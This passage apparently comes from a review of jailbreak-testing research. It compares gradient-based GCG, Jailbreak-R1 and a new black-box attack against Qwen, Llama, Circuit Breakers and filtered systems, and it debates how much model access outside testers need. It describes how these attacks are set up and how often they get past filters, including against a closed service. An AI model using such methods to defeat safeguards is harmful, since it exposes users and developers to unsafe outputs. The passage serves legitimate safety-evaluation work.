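| Target | GCG (gradient) | Jailbreak-R1 (black-box) | New attack (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a filter | not applicable | 38% | 55% |
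| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 13% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers with a filter | not applicable | 7% | 35% |

The judge's mistakes inflate these rates, especially for Circuit Breakers, but human checks still found that the new attack succeeded much more often than the untrained attack it builds on. A tester with only GCG would have concluded that Circuit Breakers stopped every attack.

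The comparison doesn't show that gradients are useless, because the attacks also have different goals. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, while the new attack is designed to raise the judge's score for the whole reply. GCG is also an old baseline, and the best algorithms in *Claudini* did far better with the same compute. GCG did almost as well as the new attack on Qwen2.5 7B without a filter, where it can run normally.

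The one closed service in the study was GLM-5.3-Flash, an inexpensive reasoning model with an undisclosed filter. With 128 attempts per request, the new attack succeeded on 85% of requests after training against this service, and on 92.5% after training against Qwen2.5 32B instead. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5%. These results support the claim that the method works on closed systems with filters, but the researchers did not test it against the leading American models.

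AutoAttack also doesn't fit well as a precedent for using a single black-box attack, because three of its four attacks use gradients. No attack in the table was best on every target, since Jailbreak-R1 beat the new attack on Qwen2.5 7B. The precedent from image research supports using a shared set of different attacks, including gradient-based ones wherever the tester can use them.

### Facts in dispute and different questions

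Much of the disagreement comes from conflating access with method. Casper and colleagues argue about what a tester should be allowed to see, while Limbach and colleagues argue about which attack everyone should run. A tester with full access can also run the black-box attack. Full access makes the filter less of an obstacle too, since the tester can attack the model and the filter separately, and NIST mentions gradient or other search methods that target several models at once.

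The argument for using black-box tests because the best models are closed applies only to outsiders. A researcher without the weights may have no other choice. The models' developers have the weights and can compute gradients, so they can't use the same argument to leave gradient attacks out of their own tests.

The relevant success rate depends on who the attacker is. On Qwen2.5 7B, the new attack succeeded on 87% of requests without a filter and 55% with one. The lower figure matters to a company worried about attacks by its customers, whose requests pass through the filter. Someone who had stolen the weights would run the model without the filter and could also fine-tune it, so even 87% may understate that risk. A public ranking of models needs a test that works the same way on all of them, even if a different attack would find more errors in each.

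Experiments could settle other disagreements. One is how much gradients add when two attacks have the same goal, permitted texts and compute. *Claudini* found a large benefit for producing random sequences, but few studies have made an equally fair comparison on readable text. It is also unclear whether tampering predicts text failures in models that don't descend from Llama 3 8B.

The risk of giving outsiders more access is also disputed. Gradients and internal activity could help a tester reconstruct a model. But withholding them doesn't remove the risk, since researchers have already worked out some internal dimensions of commercial models from information available through their interfaces. Casper and colleagues describe ways for testers to use gradients without taking the weights away. A tester could develop code on a mock version of the model, and the developer could then run it on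 its own servers. Testers could also work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues think such safeguards can probably reduce the risk to an acceptable level, though they note that some of the technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use with large models.
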